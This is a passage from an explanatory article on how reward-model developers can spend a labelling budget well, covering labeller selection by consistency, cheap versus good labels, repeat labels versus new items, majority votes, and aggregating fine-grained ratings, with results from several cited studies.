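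Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which rewards would produce identical data under each kind of feedback, and so would be indistinguishable even with unlimited labels. Adding a second kind of feedback rules out every reward that fits only the first. Any remaining ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining rewards lead to the same behaviour.

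Suppose one source measures how much users value accuracy with a standard error of 1 and how much they value brevity with a standard error of 10, and another source does the reverse. Multiplying the evidence from both sources gives a standard error of about 1 for both accuracy and brevity. This works well because, unlike in Alice's case, each source has a large standard error for what it measures badly, instead of a small one around a wrong estimate.

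Developers can also save labels by choosing whom to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) simulated 21 labellers with the same taste in restaurants but different values of β, from 0 to 4. For each question, their method picked the labeller whose answer was likely to improve the reward estimate most. After 100 questions, its estimate was more accurate than those from asking labellers at random or always asking the most consistent one.

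The most consistent labeller isn't always the best choice. Suppose the developer already knows that A is better than B and wants to know by how much. If the true gap is 3, a labeller with β = 4 practically always picks A, which reveals almost nothing new. A labeller with β = 1 picks B about 5% of the time, and how often she does so indicates the size of the gap. Each of her answers provides over 400 times as much information about the gap as an answer from the β = 4 labeller. The method therefore tended to ask consistent labellers first, to find the order, and less consistent ones later, to estimate the gaps.

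The simulation assumes that the developer knows every labeller's β and that all labellers want the same thing, so it probably overstates the savings in a real project. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) drops the first assumption by estimating each β, and also accounts for what each labeller charges.

Less reliable labels can be the better purchase when the budget is small, because they are cheaper. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares good labels at $1 each with weak ones at 10 cents. Averaged over five two-way classification tasks, it was best to buy only weak labels with budgets of up to $64, a mixture with budgets from $256 to $1,024, and only good labels above that. One would expect this pattern if the weak labels contained systematic errors.

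### Another label or another item?

A developer with a fixed budget can collect several labels on each item or spread the labels over more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compares these strategies for predicting how a panel of people would label each item. Spreading the labels worked better in all 15 budget conditions, and the difference was significant in 14. Extra labels on the same item also improved predictions, but the second extra label helped only 32% to 38% as much as the first.

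Spreading labels across new pairs is probably the better default for training a reward model too. A label on a new pair contains about as much information as a repeat label, and it also covers a new prompt and new answers. Collecting several labels per pair on a small random subset is still useful for measuring error and disagreement.

The advice can be the opposite for testing. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed total number of responses, comparisons between two AI models can be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 responses per item. This is plausible when the test measures how well each model matches the spread of people's answers, because a few responses per item give a poor estimate of that spread.

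If a developer collects several labels per item, training on all of them is usually better than training on their majority vote. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) proves for a standard statistical model that, with m labels per item, keeping only the majority vote increases the variance by a factor of about √m. With nine labels on each of 1,000 items, this would make the 9,000 labels only about as informative as 3,000.

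Majority votes also exaggerate preferences. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a majority of nine random people prefers A 73% of the time, and a reward model trained on those votes learns a reward gap between A and B of 1.01 instead of 0.41. This exaggeration is a mistake when the other 40% want something different, but it does no harm when the question has a right answer and the goal is to find it. For example, taking the majority of three votes nearly halved the errors in OpenAI's summary labels.

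*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a middle course in which every item is labelled once and each further label goes to whichever item is least certain. The repeat labels therefore go where they could change the result. But this works badly when people genuinely disagree, because an evenly split item stays uncertain and keeps receiving labels. Limiting the number of labels per item, as the same paper does in another strategy, would prevent this.

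### Finer ratings and fewer people

Better use of detailed ratings can also reduce the number of people needed. For *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025), Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues had 39 people in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives. Each answer was a rating on an 11-point scale. The researchers used the ratings of some of the first 20 people to predict the spread of ratings among the other 19.

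They compared a simple average of the ratings, adjusted towards typical answers, with a small neural network trained to make the prediction. On a five-point scale, the network predicted as well as the average with 44% fewer people, about 10 instead of 18. On the 11-point scale, it needed 54% fewer. With yes-or-no answers, it needed almost as many people as the average did, about 17 instead of 18.

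The network probably gains by learning each person's habits. If a usually harsh rater is only mildly negative about something, other people are likely to be positive. A yes-or-no answer would hide how negative the rating was, and a simple average ignores who gave it. In effect, the network corrects for some of the stable differences between people that t² represents in the variance formula.

The savings are smaller for reward models. When Kagrecha and colleagues used measures of error closer to those in reward-model training, the network needed 29% fewer people on a five-point scale. The network also needs training data. In their example, averaging 20 ratings on each of 10,000 questions takes 200,000 ratings. The network needs 14 ratings per question plus 20,000 for training. That makes 160,000 in total, a saving of 20%.

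They did not train a reward model on the results, and their data was unusually favourable because the same people answered every question. In ordinary preference data, most people label only a small share of the items, and many pairs have just one label. They also converted the original 11-point ratings to five-point and yes-or-no ones, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have answered on the shorter scales. Still, developers who now reduce graded comparisons to binary labels could keep the original ratings and a code identifying each labeller with almost no extra effort.
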